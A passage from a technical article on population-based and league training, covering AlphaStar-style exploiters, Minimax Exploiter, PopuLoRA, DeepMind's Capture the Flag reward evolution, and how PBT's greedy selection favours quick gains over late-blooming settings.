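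max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds at which the error is lowest. Sending a unit to look at the enemy's base usually lowers the error, so scouting pays even before it helps to win. The error tends to grow as a game becomes more complicated, and the agent pays no penalty for that. In a five-day test, opponent modelling raised the main agent's win rate against one specialised opponent from 22% to 52%, and against three others by six to ten percentage points.

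Huang and colleagues then compared main agents after ten days of training on the same resources, using every player in both leagues as opponents.

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the hardest opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The AlphaStar agent had never met ROA-Star's unusual exploiters in training, so the 1% partly reflects that unfamiliarity. Matches against people avoid this problem. The 50-day agent played 20 matches against each of three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, and won 10, 12 and 10 respectively. It also played two best-of-three series against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 1–2.

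ROA-Star led early in the 20-match series, but its win rate fell as the professionals tried new strategies. The professionals could study replays between matches, while the agent's weights stayed fixed. Even so, none found a strategy that beat it consistently.

### Using the main agent's judgement as a reward

Win/loss reward is slow to learn from because an exploiter may make its decisive move early in a match but receive no reward until the end. The main agent's network has already trained for a long time to evaluate positions, which the agent must do to choose its moves. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) turns those evaluations into a reward for the exploiter.

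The method relies on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write Q_i(s, a) for the total reward that exploiter i can expect after taking action a in position s, and V_j for the value of a position to the main agent j. Leaving out discounting,

Q_i(s, a) = expected value of [R_i − V_j(s′)],

where R_i is the immediate reward and s′ is the next position. A move is good for the exploiter to the extent that it leaves the main agent in a bad position.

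In practice the main agent's estimates are imperfect. They reflect the opponents it trained against, and the exploiter is a new opponent. Bairamian and colleagues therefore add only a small share of the estimate to the game's own reward:

R_minimax = R_i − α·γ·(1 − d)·max Q_j(s′, a′).

The maximum is over the main agent's possible replies a′, α sets the weight of the main agent's evaluation, γ is the discount factor, and d is 1 when the match ends and 0 otherwise. With α = 0, the exploiter receives only the win/loss reward. The designers shift the added term so that it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter might keep collecting bonuses by staying in a good position instead of finishing the match.

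Their largest test used *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game by Ubisoft, with a reward of +10 for a win and −10 for a loss. At α = 0.01, the shifted term subtracts nothing from the exploiter's reward when the main agent predicts a certain loss for itself, about 0.1 when it predicts an even fight, and about 0.2 when it predicts a certain win. The agent can act up to ten times a second, so these small amounts add up within a duel.

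Smaller games show how far the opponent's judgement can replace a long reward horizon. Bairamian and colleagues trained a learner on that judgement with α = 1 and a discount factor of zero in its own updates, which made it myopic. In noughts and crosses, where the opponent judged every position perfectly, the myopic learner did as well as the Minimax Exploiter. In Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, it lost most of its games. The Minimax Exploiter, which also looked ahead for itself, still learned faster than an ordinary win/loss learner. A myopic agent can only be as far-sighted as whoever judges its moves, and the overseer that Farquhar and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

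The *For Honor* league had one main agent and one main exploiter. Each exploiter trained against a frozen main agent until it won 85% of duels. The main agent kept its weights between generations, but each new exploiter started from random weights. Four versions of the league differed only in the exploiter's reward. In 24 hours, the league with Minimax Exploiters completed 11 exploiters in each of three runs. Leagues that rewarded exploiters for landing hits or penalised them for taking hits completed nine in their best runs, and the win/loss league completed even fewer.

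In a longer comparison of about 100 hours, the totals were 16 with the minimax reward and 13 with win/loss. Most of the benefit seems to come early, since the shorter runs reached 11 after a day. Hand-made rewards can do better in simple games, such as a version of Atari *Boxing* where rewarding every hit worked best. In *For Honor*, however, the main agent from the best minimax run won 66% to 80% of its 1,000 duels against each of the other three main agents.

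The minimax reward leaves the exploiter's horizon at one match but signals success earlier. The target is frozen and can't learn from defeat while the exploiter is training, so the exploiter neither gains nor loses by teaching it. Later exploiters face a harder opponent, though they may also get better guidance if the main agent has learned to recognise the positions in which it used to lose. The exploiters don't form a lineage that could benefit from this. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the bluffing card game Coup, in which a new main exploiter starts from random weights each time the league stores a copy of its champion.

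### Language models that train against each other

The choice of opponent matters for language models too. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared several kinds of opponent and found self-play the most effective. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that models trained against a fixed expert overfit, and that one trained on a simple form of poker did badly at other kinds of game. Choosing opponents doesn't give any model more descendants, but a method from 2026 adds a copying step.

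*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trains four teachers and four students on Python problems. All eight share one frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and each has its own *adapter*, a small set of extra trainable weights. A teacher writes problems, a student attempts each one eight times, and a program checks the answers.

A teacher resembles an exploiter because its reward generally rises as its student fails more often. The reward for a valid problem is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. If every attempt fails, however, the reward is zero, so the teacher has no incentive to write impossible problems. A form of PFSP matches each teacher with a student and favours close contests, whereas AlphaStar usually favours the hardest opponents.

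Every ten training steps, the outer loop ranks the four teachers and four students separately by a cautious estimate of their skill, and replaces the weakest in each group. It creates the replacement by randomly changing the weights of one top-ranked adapter or mixing the weights of two. This is selection among lineages, and it can happen about 20 times in each role during a 200-step run. Unlike an agent in ordinary PBT, a child can belong to two lineages.

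Selection here gives a slow-starting trait little time. In a separate test, new children needed 10 to 20 steps, or one or two selection intervals, to regain their parents' reward level, so a child may face its first ranking before it has recovered. But only the last of four adapters loses its place, so an adapter can survive a temporary drop in reward if one rival is doing worse.

A teacher whose problems help a student improve will get less reward from that student later. Other teachers will meet the same, stronger student, so they share the loss. Selection against good teaching should therefore be weaker than if the first teacher bore the whole loss, though Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not set out to test this.

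They compared the population with a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems. That adapter drifted towards trivial programs, such as one that multiplies a number by three, and solved nearly all of them. The population's problems became more complex. The population's adapters averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, against 17.3% for the single adapter, and 38.2% against 34.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Each adapter in the population received as much training as the single one, so the population used about eight times as much in total, but its running time was only 1.31 times as long because the adapters shared the base model.

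The copying step probably accounts for only part of this gain, because one teacher and one student, with no population to select from, beat the lone adapter on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues regard the separation of roles as the main cause.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lengthens the horizon without selection. Two language models play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in episodes of 20 rounds. One is an ordinary learner that updates after every episode. The other, the *shaper*, updates only after a whole trial, during which its opponent updates several times. The shaper can therefore learn to account for how its play changes what the opponent learns. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, an exploiter trained this way would have a reason to hold back its best attack.

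## Capture the Flag: evolving an agent's rewards and settings

By 2018, DeepMind had trained agents for the team game Capture the Flag using its population-based training (PBT), which has a simpler copying step than PopuLoRA's. The agents inherited weights, settings and a table of numbers that set what they were rewarded for from stronger agents. The outer loop could therefore change what the inner loop reinforced, although it still selected agents by whether they won their matches.

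### The PBT loop

Each member of a PBT population has its own weights, settings and latest score. The settings, or *hyperparameters*, control how training changes the weights. For example, the learning rate sets the size of each update. In the 2017 paper by Jaderberg and colleagues, every member runs the same loop in parallel.

1. **Train.** The learning rule updates the member's weights under its current settings.
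2. **Evaluate.** A test or recent results give the member a score, which serves as its fitness.
3. **Copy.** Once the member has trained for long enough since its last change, the outer loop compares it with others. A member that is doing badly takes over the weights and settings of a better one.
4. **Vary.** The new copy's settings change a little. Either each one goes up or down by 20%, or the procedure draws new values from the original range. The weights stay as they were.

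Training then continues from the copied weights. Members go through the loop at their own pace, so the population has no fixed generations. At the end, the designers keep the member with the highest score.

The copy step requires a rule for who copies whom. Under *truncation selection*, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a *binary tournament*, each member picks another at random and copies it if its score is higher. An average member, such as the one ranked 15th in a population of 30, keeps its weights under truncation selection but has a 14 in 29 chance of losing them at every comparison in a binary tournament. Jaderberg and colleagues tried both rules on networks that generate images and found truncation selection slightly better.

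A toy problem in the same paper illustrates why PBT copies weights. Two workers each hold a pair of numbers that starts at (0.9, 0.9). The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squares, so the best score is 1.2, at (0, 0). Neither worker can train on the score itself. One can only shrink its first number, and the other only its second. Working alone, each ends with one number at zero and the other at 0.9, which scores 0.39. Jaderberg and colleagues then had the weaker worker copy the other's numbers every four updates and slightly change its own direction of training. The workers then reached the best score, because a lineage could train in one direction, then in another, and keep what it gained from both.

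Copying both weights and settings also worked best on real tasks. On four tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, populations of 20 agents that copied both averaged a score of 68. The average was 55 when agents copied only weights, 43 when they copied only settings, and 58 when they copied nothing and trained separately. Four tasks are a small sample, and the results varied a lot between them, but only copying both clearly beat separate training.

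When weights and settings are copied together, a poor setting can spread because it belongs to an agent with good weights. Later comparisons remove it only if it makes the descendants noticeably worse.

A lineage also benefits from settings it no longer has, because their effects remain in the weights. In one maze task, the outer loop gradually increased the agents' *unroll length*, the number of steps of experience that the inner loop's learning rule connects in a single update. Longer values helped the agents learn to remember where the goal was. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with the settings PBT had reached by the end. These agents did worse than agents trained with PBT throughout, so the sequence of settings mattered.

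### How fast one lineage can take over

Suppose a population of 30 uses truncation selection, so that at each copy step the bottom six members each copy one of the top six at random. One lineage starts with a single member, and its members always rank above everyone else. Each of the six copiers picks that first member with a probability of one in six, so the lineage can expect one new copy. With two members in the top six it can expect two, and once it fills the top six it gains every copy. If each step brings the expected number, the lineage grows like this:

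1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26, 30.

The last step adds only four because only four outsiders remain. The lineage has filled the population in seven steps.

This calculation assumes that all members reach the copy step together and that varying the settings never makes a copy rank below an agent outside the lineage. It also ignores luck, which matters most in the first step, when there is a one in three chance that no other agent copies the lineage's only member. Allowing for luck raises the average slightly, to about 7.3 steps.

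A lineage takes little longer to spread through a larger population, because it doubles each round at first. With 80 members, the same calculation gives eight rounds of comparison. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of up to 80 on Atari games, where eight rounds would take 8 million to 80 million of the 250 million steps for which each agent trained. A lineage spreads about as fast under a binary tournament. In a population of 30, a lineage that always wins its comparisons would have about 13 members after four rounds and 27 after six.

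In real runs, a lineage seldom ranks first every time, which is probably why large rival branches lasted so long in Jaderberg and colleagues' family trees. But one lineage can easily take over the population before a slow-starting rival begins to improve, which is one reason PBT tends to favour quick gains.

### Two objectives

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied PBT to Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. They described the work in a 2018 paper, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, and published it in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

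Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it back to its own base while its own flag is there. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and is sent back to base. The agents see only the pixels on the screen and act 15 times a second, so each makes 4,500 decisions in a match.

An agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. The agents began with random play, so they would hardly ever have found a winning sequence by chance. AlphaStar's agents did learn from wins and losses, but they began as skilled imitators of human players.

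The solution was to reward events during the match. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent p has a table w_p that gives a reward for each kind. If ρ_t is the event at step t, the inner loop trains the agent to maximise

J_inner = expected value of w_p(ρ_0) + γ·w_p(ρ_1) + γ²·w_p(ρ_2) + … up to the end of the match.

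The outer loop chooses the table w_p and the agent's other settings φ_p to maximise

J_outer(w_p, φ_p) = probability that agent p's team wins, once p has trained on J_inner with w_p and φ_p.

Both quantities are averages over maps, teammates and opponents.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the outer loop as a "meta-game" in which a move is a choice of rewards and settings and the payoff is winning matches. Reinforcement learning determines what kind of agent results from that choice, as the rules of an ordinary game determine what follows from a move.

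The inner loop has a much shorter horizon than the outer loop. The discount factor γ was 0.99 for every agent, so a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 1% of its value. In practice, this gives the inner loop a horizon of about half a minute, a tenth of the match, while the outer loop counts the final result in full.

The table of rewards connects the two. Suppose chasing down an opponent who has the flag often decides a match several minutes later. The inner loop gives almost no weight to anything that far off. But if an agent's table has a large reward for tagging a flag carrier, the agent earns that reward within seconds and learns to chase. If chasing then wins matches, PBT copies the table to other agents. This lets an effect that takes minutes to appear influence a learner whose updates cover only seconds.

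PBT spreads a reward table because agents trained with it have won, so outcomes influence the learner indirectly, through its rewards. The overseer that Farquhar and colleagues propose for myopic agents does not wait for outcomes in this way. In this system, the outer loop measures only match results, so outcomes after the end of a match have no influence on training.

### Who plays whom, and who copies whom

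The population had 30 agents, all still learning, with no frozen players as opponents like those in AlphaStar's league. To set up a match, the system picked one agent at random, then picked three others, favouring those of similar skill, and divided the four into teams at random. It favoured similar skill because agents learn more from matches whose result is uncertain. An agent the first had an even chance of beating was about seven times as likely to be picked as one it would beat 83% of the time.

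Fitness was an Elo rating based on training matches. The rating treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, so an agent rates highly if teams tend to win when it is on them. Over many matches, the ratings can separate an agent's contribution from its teammate's, because the teammate plays most of its matches with other partners. This can limit how much an agent benefits rival lineages by helping its teammates win.

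For the copy step, the outer loop periodically paired each agent with another at random and used their ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, copying happened if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this means an agent with a 60% chance of winning would copy a weaker one. But the same passage describes the "losing" agent copying the "better" one, so an agent probably copied a rival that had at least a 70% chance of beating it. The rival would then need a rating about 74 points higher, and an agent that was only slightly behind would keep its weights.

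Each copy received the stronger agent's weights, reward table and settings. Each reward and setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. If the 13 rewards varied independently, about half of all copies started with their parent's exact reward table. After varying its settings, an agent played 1,000 games before it could vary them again, which gave the inner loop time to learn under the new values. That is 4.5 million steps, within the range of intervals in the 2017 experiments. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, which allowed at most 450 such rounds.

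PBT also adjusted the learning rate, the strength of a bonus for varied actions, and the weights of two extra learning tasks. The agent's memory consisted of two linked networks, one updating at every step and a slower one updating every 5 to 20 steps. PBT selected the slower network's interval.

The designers decided in advance that eight of the 13 events should bring a reward and the other five a penalty. Each agent started with random values for these events, between 0.1 and 10 in size. A change of 20% can make a penalty larger or smaller but can't turn it into a reward, so selection could change how much each event mattered but not whether it was rewarded or penalized.

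### How the rewards changed

Early in training, the agents' tables gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they followed teammates very often, but they later mostly stopped. Towards the end they defended their home base more often, which is consistent with the larger penalty for conceding a flag.

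A plausible explanation is that different rewards are useful at different stages. A beginner has to learn that flags matter, and picking one up is the easiest flag event. Once every agent can do that, matches depend more on stopping the other side. A single fixed table of rewards would have to serve both purposes. Similarly, agents in the maze task did best with an unroll length that changed as they learned.

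Jaderberg and colleagues tested the value of evolving rewards by training other agents with the standard *Quake III* points, which they describe as hand-tuned. An agent gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging a flag carrier and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. All other events score zero.

One comparison used a simpler task called *fetch*, in which two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents. None of the agents in the table had trained on this task.

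| Training in Capture the Flag | Flags per match in *fetch* |
|---|---|
| Self-play with *Quake III* points | 9 |
| PBT with *Quake III* points | 14 |
| PBT with evolved rewards | 23 |
| PBT with evolved rewards and two-speed memory | 37 |

The middle two rows differ only in their rewards, so the rise from 14 to 23 flags comes from evolving them. The two-speed memory added another 14. *Fetch* measures navigation and cooperation, but not defence.

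The comparison may overstate the benefit of evolution, because the *Quake III* points include no penalties, so an agent loses nothing when opponents tag it or capture a flag. The designers included penalties for these events in the evolving tables from the start, and some of the improvement could come from having them, whatever their size. A run with one sensible fixed table covering all 13 events would separate the effect of evolution from the effect of the penalties, but the paper's comparisons don't include one.

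Results in the full game agree with those in *fetch*. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the published version, plots the agents' ratings during training. The full agent overtook average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000, and finished with a rating of nearly 1,600. The rating of the agent trained by self-play with *Quake III* points levelled off below that of strong human players.

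### Matches against people

Jaderberg and colleagues held a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games, mixing humans and agents at random as teammates and opponents. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags a game than a team of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then in only 5% of matches. In a survey, the participants rated the agents more collaborative than the other humans.

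The agents had faster reactions and better aim than the human players. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for the humans, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. DeepMind later trained agents that saw everything with a delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players won only 21% of matches against them.

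The agents' hardest test was against two professional games testers, who played as a team and could talk to each other. The testers first practised on one complicated map that the agents had never seen in training. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every match, as it had during the agents' training, the testers found no reliable strategy. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

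The agents had stopped learning by then, so they could not change their routes in response. Training had given them little reason to vary their routes on a particular map. Studying one map for hours would have helped an opponent only in later matches on that map, and the indoor training maps changed from one match to the next. Agents could therefore keep winning in training even if they were predictable on a single map.

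### What happens to a costly habit

Evolved rewards can preserve a habit that at first makes an agent lose more matches. Suppose one agent's table has an unusually large penalty for conceding a flag. The agent stays near its own base, captures few flags and loses more often than before. In AlphaStar's league, the inner loop would weaken this habit, because most of its reward came from winning. In Capture the Flag, the inner loop keeps reinforcing defence, because the agent's reward comes from the table and winning adds nothing to it directly.

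The outer loop then determines whether the habit survives. The threshold for copying a rival appears to be about 74 rating points. If the agent's rating falls by 50 points, it will probably not copy rivals that were its equals before the fall, and it can go on practising until it defends well enough to win. PBT may then copy its weights and table together, so its descendants inherit both the skill and the reward that keeps them using it. If its rating falls by 150 points, it will probably copy one of those rivals before it has learned to defend properly.

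An agent can therefore survive a small temporary loss, but the outer loop gives it no credit for future wins. The loop spreads the defender's table because of past results, even though the copies may use that table for thousands of future matches.

A takeover by one lineage also changes the training matches, because the population supplies all the teammates and opponents. Every agent then trains with and against close relatives, and a habit that works well against outsiders may no longer raise an agent's rating. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method.

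### Evolving the discount factor

In Capture the Flag, selection could change what the agents earned reward for but not how steeply the inner loop discounted later rewards. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used PBT to change both in a related system for simulated two-a-side football. PBT adjusted the extra rewards that players received during a match and a separate discount factor for each of these rewards. This was meant to help players move from short-sighted pursuit of the extra rewards towards the team's long-term result.

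If players with a higher discount factor win more matches, PBT will copy that value to the rest of the population, and the inner loop's reward horizon will grow without any decision by the designers. The horizon can't grow past the end of the match, where the sum of rewards stops. Designers who want a myopic learner would have to keep PBT from varying the discount factor.

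## Why population-based training favours quick gains

A PBT run can last hundreds of millions of steps, and its designers want the best possible agent at the end. But the outer loop compares agents many times during the run, and each comparison uses only their scores so far. Jaderberg and colleagues described the method as "inherently greedy" when they introduced it in 2017. Later experiments measured how much this greediness harms the final agent. The simplest concern the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

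### Cutting the learning rate too early

Many networks train best if the learning rate stays high for much of the run and then falls. Large updates help a network find better solutions, but they also make it overshoot, which keeps its score down until the rate falls. Cutting the rate lets the network settle, so its score rises at once, but it then has less chance of finding a better solution. If one network's rate falls now and another's falls later, the first will probably rank higher at the next comparison, even if the second would have finished well ahead.

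Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Each of 50 workers trained an image-recognition network. PBT compared the workers every 2,400 steps, using truncation selection on the top and bottom quarters, and adjusted only the learning rate. The benchmark was a hand-tuned schedule that raises the learning rate during the first five passes through the photographs, holds it steady, and divides it by ten at the 30th, 60th and 80th passes. Fifty workers followed this schedule, each with a different peak rate.

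After each run, Dalibard and Jaderberg traced the sequence of learning rates behind the best network and used it to train a new network from scratch. The new network inherited no weights, so its accuracy depends on the schedule and not on whether an earlier network happened to train well. The table gives averages over five runs. They propose FIRE PBT as a remedy for the bias toward quick gains.

| Source of the schedule | Workers | Test accuracy |
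|---|---|---|
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned | 50 | 76.6% |

PBT began to lower the learning rate almost immediately and lost about five percentage points of accuracy. One pass through the photographs took about 1,240 steps, and PBT compared workers roughly every two passes. A worker that waited until the 30th pass to lower its rate would have had to survive about 15 comparisons with workers that had already lowered theirs. A lineage that always ranked first could fill the population in about seven comparisons.

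A trait that initially hurts performance must meet three conditions to spread, and a high learning rate meets two of them. Copies inherit it, and the better weights it eventually produces belong to its own lineage. It fails the third condition, timing, because the benefit arrives many comparisons after the initial loss.

PBT does not always make this mistake. When Jaderberg and colleagues used it to train English–German translation networks, it found a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one, and the translations were slightly better. In both schedules the rate starts very low, jumps about a thousandfold and then declines. Perhaps an early decline suits that task, in which case the best choice for the short term would mostly also be the best for the long term.

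### Scoring weights by how well their successors train

FIRE PBT divides most of the workers into sub-populations and sets the rest aside as *evaluators*. The simplest version has two sub-populations. The first is greedy and runs ordinary PBT, using current accuracy as fitness. The second, the *parent* sub-population, also replaces its worse members with copies of its better ones, but uses the evaluators to determine fitness.

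1. An evaluator copies the weights of one parent and the learning rate of the best greedy worker.
2. It trains with this combination and records its accuracy along the way.
3. The outer loop compares the resulting curve with those from other parents. It lines up each pair at the point where they have the same accuracy, then checks which climbs higher over the same number of further steps.
4. A parent's fitness is the sum of its leads and deficits in these comparisons.
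5. If the evaluator is improving reliably faster than the greedy worker whose rate it borrowed, that worker takes over the evaluator's weights.

Suppose parent A has a high learning rate and an accuracy of 60%, while parent B has a lower rate and an accuracy of 66%. Ordinary PBT would rank B higher. Evaluators train copies of both at the greedy workers' low learning rate. A's copy climbs to 66% and reaches 72% after another 2,000 steps. B's copy starts at 66% and reaches only 69% in 2,000 steps. A has the higher fitness because its copy improved more from the same accuracy.

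A has never cut its own learning rate. Its fitness comes from what a successor achieved with A's weights after a cut. Ordinary PBT would count that result only if A's lineage survived long enough to make the cut itself. With more sub-populations, evaluators test each one's weights with the settings of the next. The final network's lineage can then pass through all of them in turn, ending in the greedy one.

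The method still has to extrapolate from short trials. On ImageNet, an evaluator that was not clearly succeeding stopped after about 7,200 steps, or six passes through the training images. Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that if two networks have similar accuracy and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will finish ahead. A network that improves quickly and then levels off would break this assumption. When two networks' accuracy curves never reach the same value, the procedure lowers the higher curve by a constant and checks whether it still climbs faster. This also assumes that progress slows steadily as training continues.

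Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, for 6 billion steps. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than either PBT or *random search*, in which each worker keeps the random settings it started with. Each method had only three runs. The designers also set a minimum wait by hand, since a parent had to train for at least a billion steps before an evaluator could test it, and the outer loop never overwrites an untested parent.

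### Comparing agents at several intervals

Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the best way to judge agents' long-term performance is to measure it directly. Their method, Multiple-Frequencies PBT (MF-PBT), lets some agents train longer before comparing them. It splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, with selection intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps.

At each comparison, the bottom two agents in a group copy its top two, as in ordinary PBT. The agents ranked fifth and sixth may instead copy a better agent from another group. If that group has a longer interval than their own, they copy both weights and settings, because losing to it suggests that their own group has got stuck. If it has a shorter interval, they copy only the weights and combine them with the settings of the best agent in their own group. If they copied the settings too, a low learning rate that had won many quick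 comparisons could spread to the groups with longer intervals.

The tests used five simulated robots, and each method could vary the learning rate and a bonus for varied actions. Random search also trained 32 agents but never copied any of them, so if PBT scores worse, its copying and re-tuning have done harm. The scores are averages over seven runs, leaving out the highest and lowest results.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
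|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The problem is clearest on Walker2D. PBT was ahead of random search after 50 million steps, but it improved by only about 1% over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. MF-PBT had the highest average score on all five robots at both 50 million and 1 billion steps, so allowing for slower gains did not put it behind early on.

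In one humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues give running on one leg as an example of the dead ends in this task. An agent that already hops quickly will fall more often while it learns to use both legs. PBT compares agents every million steps, so it may replace this agent with a copy of a better hopper before it finishes learning.

In another experiment, every agent kept the default settings, so PBT could copy weights but not change the learning rate. On some robots, PBT still did worse than 32 independent agents because repeated copying had made the population too similar to find anything new. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying weights alone beat the independent agents, and PBT got worse when it could also adjust settings. Greedy selection therefore does damage both by spreading settings that bring quick gains and by removing variety.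 MF-PBT performed well whether or not it could adjust settings.

A single longer interval solves part of the problem. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT with each of the four intervals, 50 million steps worked best for the humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Most of the longer intervals also beat random search, which involves no selection. But an interval of 50 million allows only 20 comparisons in a billion steps, so weak agents train for longer and the outer loop has few chances to adjust settings.

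Other remedies were less reliable. Increasing the population to 80 helped PBT a lot on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D, and on the humanoid PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32. Bringing back the best agents from earlier in training also helped on Hopper. On the humanoid, those stored agents were soon all stuck in the same way, as one might expect when the outer loop picks them by the same early scores.

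### Why the largest gain at each step can lose

*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduced a variant of PBT called PB2. Ordinary PBT changes settings at random, whereas PB2 uses a statistical model of past results to look for the settings that will bring the largest improvement over the next interval. A short lemma is meant to show that maximising the improvement in each interval also leads to the best final score.

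Let F(t) be an agent's score after interval t, and let f(t) = F(t) − F(t−1) be its gain in that interval. Adding up the gains cancels all the scores in between:

F(T) − F(1) = f(2) + f(3) + … + f(T).

The *regret* of a choice is the largest gain available in that interval minus the gain the choice produced. By the lemma, maximising the final score is equivalent to maximising the sum of the gains and to minimising the sum of the regrets.

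The first equivalence is simple arithmetic. The second holds only if a choice made now does not affect the gains available later, but the choice of learning rate does. Suppose a network starts with a score of 50 and trains for two intervals, each at a high or low learning rate.

| First interval | Second interval | Gains | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 10 + 3 | 63 |
| Low | High | 10 + 1 | 61 |
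| High | Low | 4 + 20 | 74 |
| High | High | 4 + 5 | 59 |

In the first interval, the low rate gains 10 and the high rate gains 4, so the greedy network uses the low rate. The best gain available to it in the second interval is 3, so it finishes on 63. Its total regret is zero because it made the best available choice both times. The network that starts with the high rate has a regret of 6 from the first interval but finishes on 74. Minimising regret therefore picks the wrong schedule, even though the final score is the starting score plus the sum of the gains.

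Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, reached the same conclusion about PB2 and the variants built on it. These methods are guaranteed to approach the results of the greedy schedule in the long run. Earlier work had wrongly claimed this guarantee for the best schedule. In experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning, the methods also tended to be greedier than variants that change settings at random. Being greedier helped on tasks where quick gains led to better final results and hurt on the others, and none of the five variants tested was best on every task.

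PB2's results fit this pattern. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained populations of four for a million steps, and PB2 beat PBT on three of four control tasks, by 24% to 57%. Doulazmi and colleagues ran much longer experiments, in which PB2 consistently fell behind random search. However, they used 32 agents, and PB2 was designed for small populations.

Ordinary PBT's greediness is a bigger problem in small populations. When Parker-Holder and colleagues ran it with four agents, it scored below random search on three of four tasks, but with eight agents it scored above random search on both tasks they repeated. They suggest that PBT drops promising settings too soon and is unlikely to explore "late bloomers". It may also have scored poorly with four agents because changing a setting by only 20% at a time explores too slowly when there are so few.

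### Longer intervals and more cautious copying

MF-PBT needs enough agents to fill several groups. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) proposed a method for small populations that runs PBT with a short interval until progress stalls, then restarts with a longer one. In one humanoid run, the interval grew from 1% of the training budget to 2% and then 4%. At each restart, half the networks get new random weights, and the other half keep shrunken versions of the old weights with some noise added. On average over eight tasks, the method matched or beat five earlier PBT variants.

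It also chooses half of the new starting settings using results from beyond the next comparison. It does this with a statistical model fitted to data from earlier restarts, where the score for each set of starting settings is the best that any network descended from it achieved. But many lineages end after a few comparisons, so their settings are scored only on what they had achieved by then. Chebykin and colleagues consider this desirable because it steers the search away from settings that produce uncompetitive networks. However, settings whose benefits come late can still score poorly, as in ordinary PBT.

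*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies PBT to language models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. Eight learners practise tasks that a program can check, such as logic puzzles and everyday jobs in simulated apps. The outer loop compares them on separate validation tasks, in one case only 55, so a small lead could easily be luck. If a learner in the bottom quarter is moderately behind the best one, it therefore keeps its weights and changes only its settings. If it is far behind, it copies another learner's weights.

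The comparisons also match learners by running time. Ordinary PBT may compare a learner that has trained for ten hours with one that has trained for twelve, which favours the one that has used more computing power. Here, the first learner's score is compared with the other's saved score from ten hours.

On all four benchmarks, the population averaged higher scores than eight independent learners with the same computing budget, over 66 or 90 hours of training per learner. When Xu and colleagues started training on the puzzles with deliberately poor settings, the independent learners lost their early gains while the population kept improving. Selection can therefore help over a long run as well as a short one. The comparison with independent learners does not show how much of the benefit came from the cautious copying rule.

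### The selection interval as a horizon

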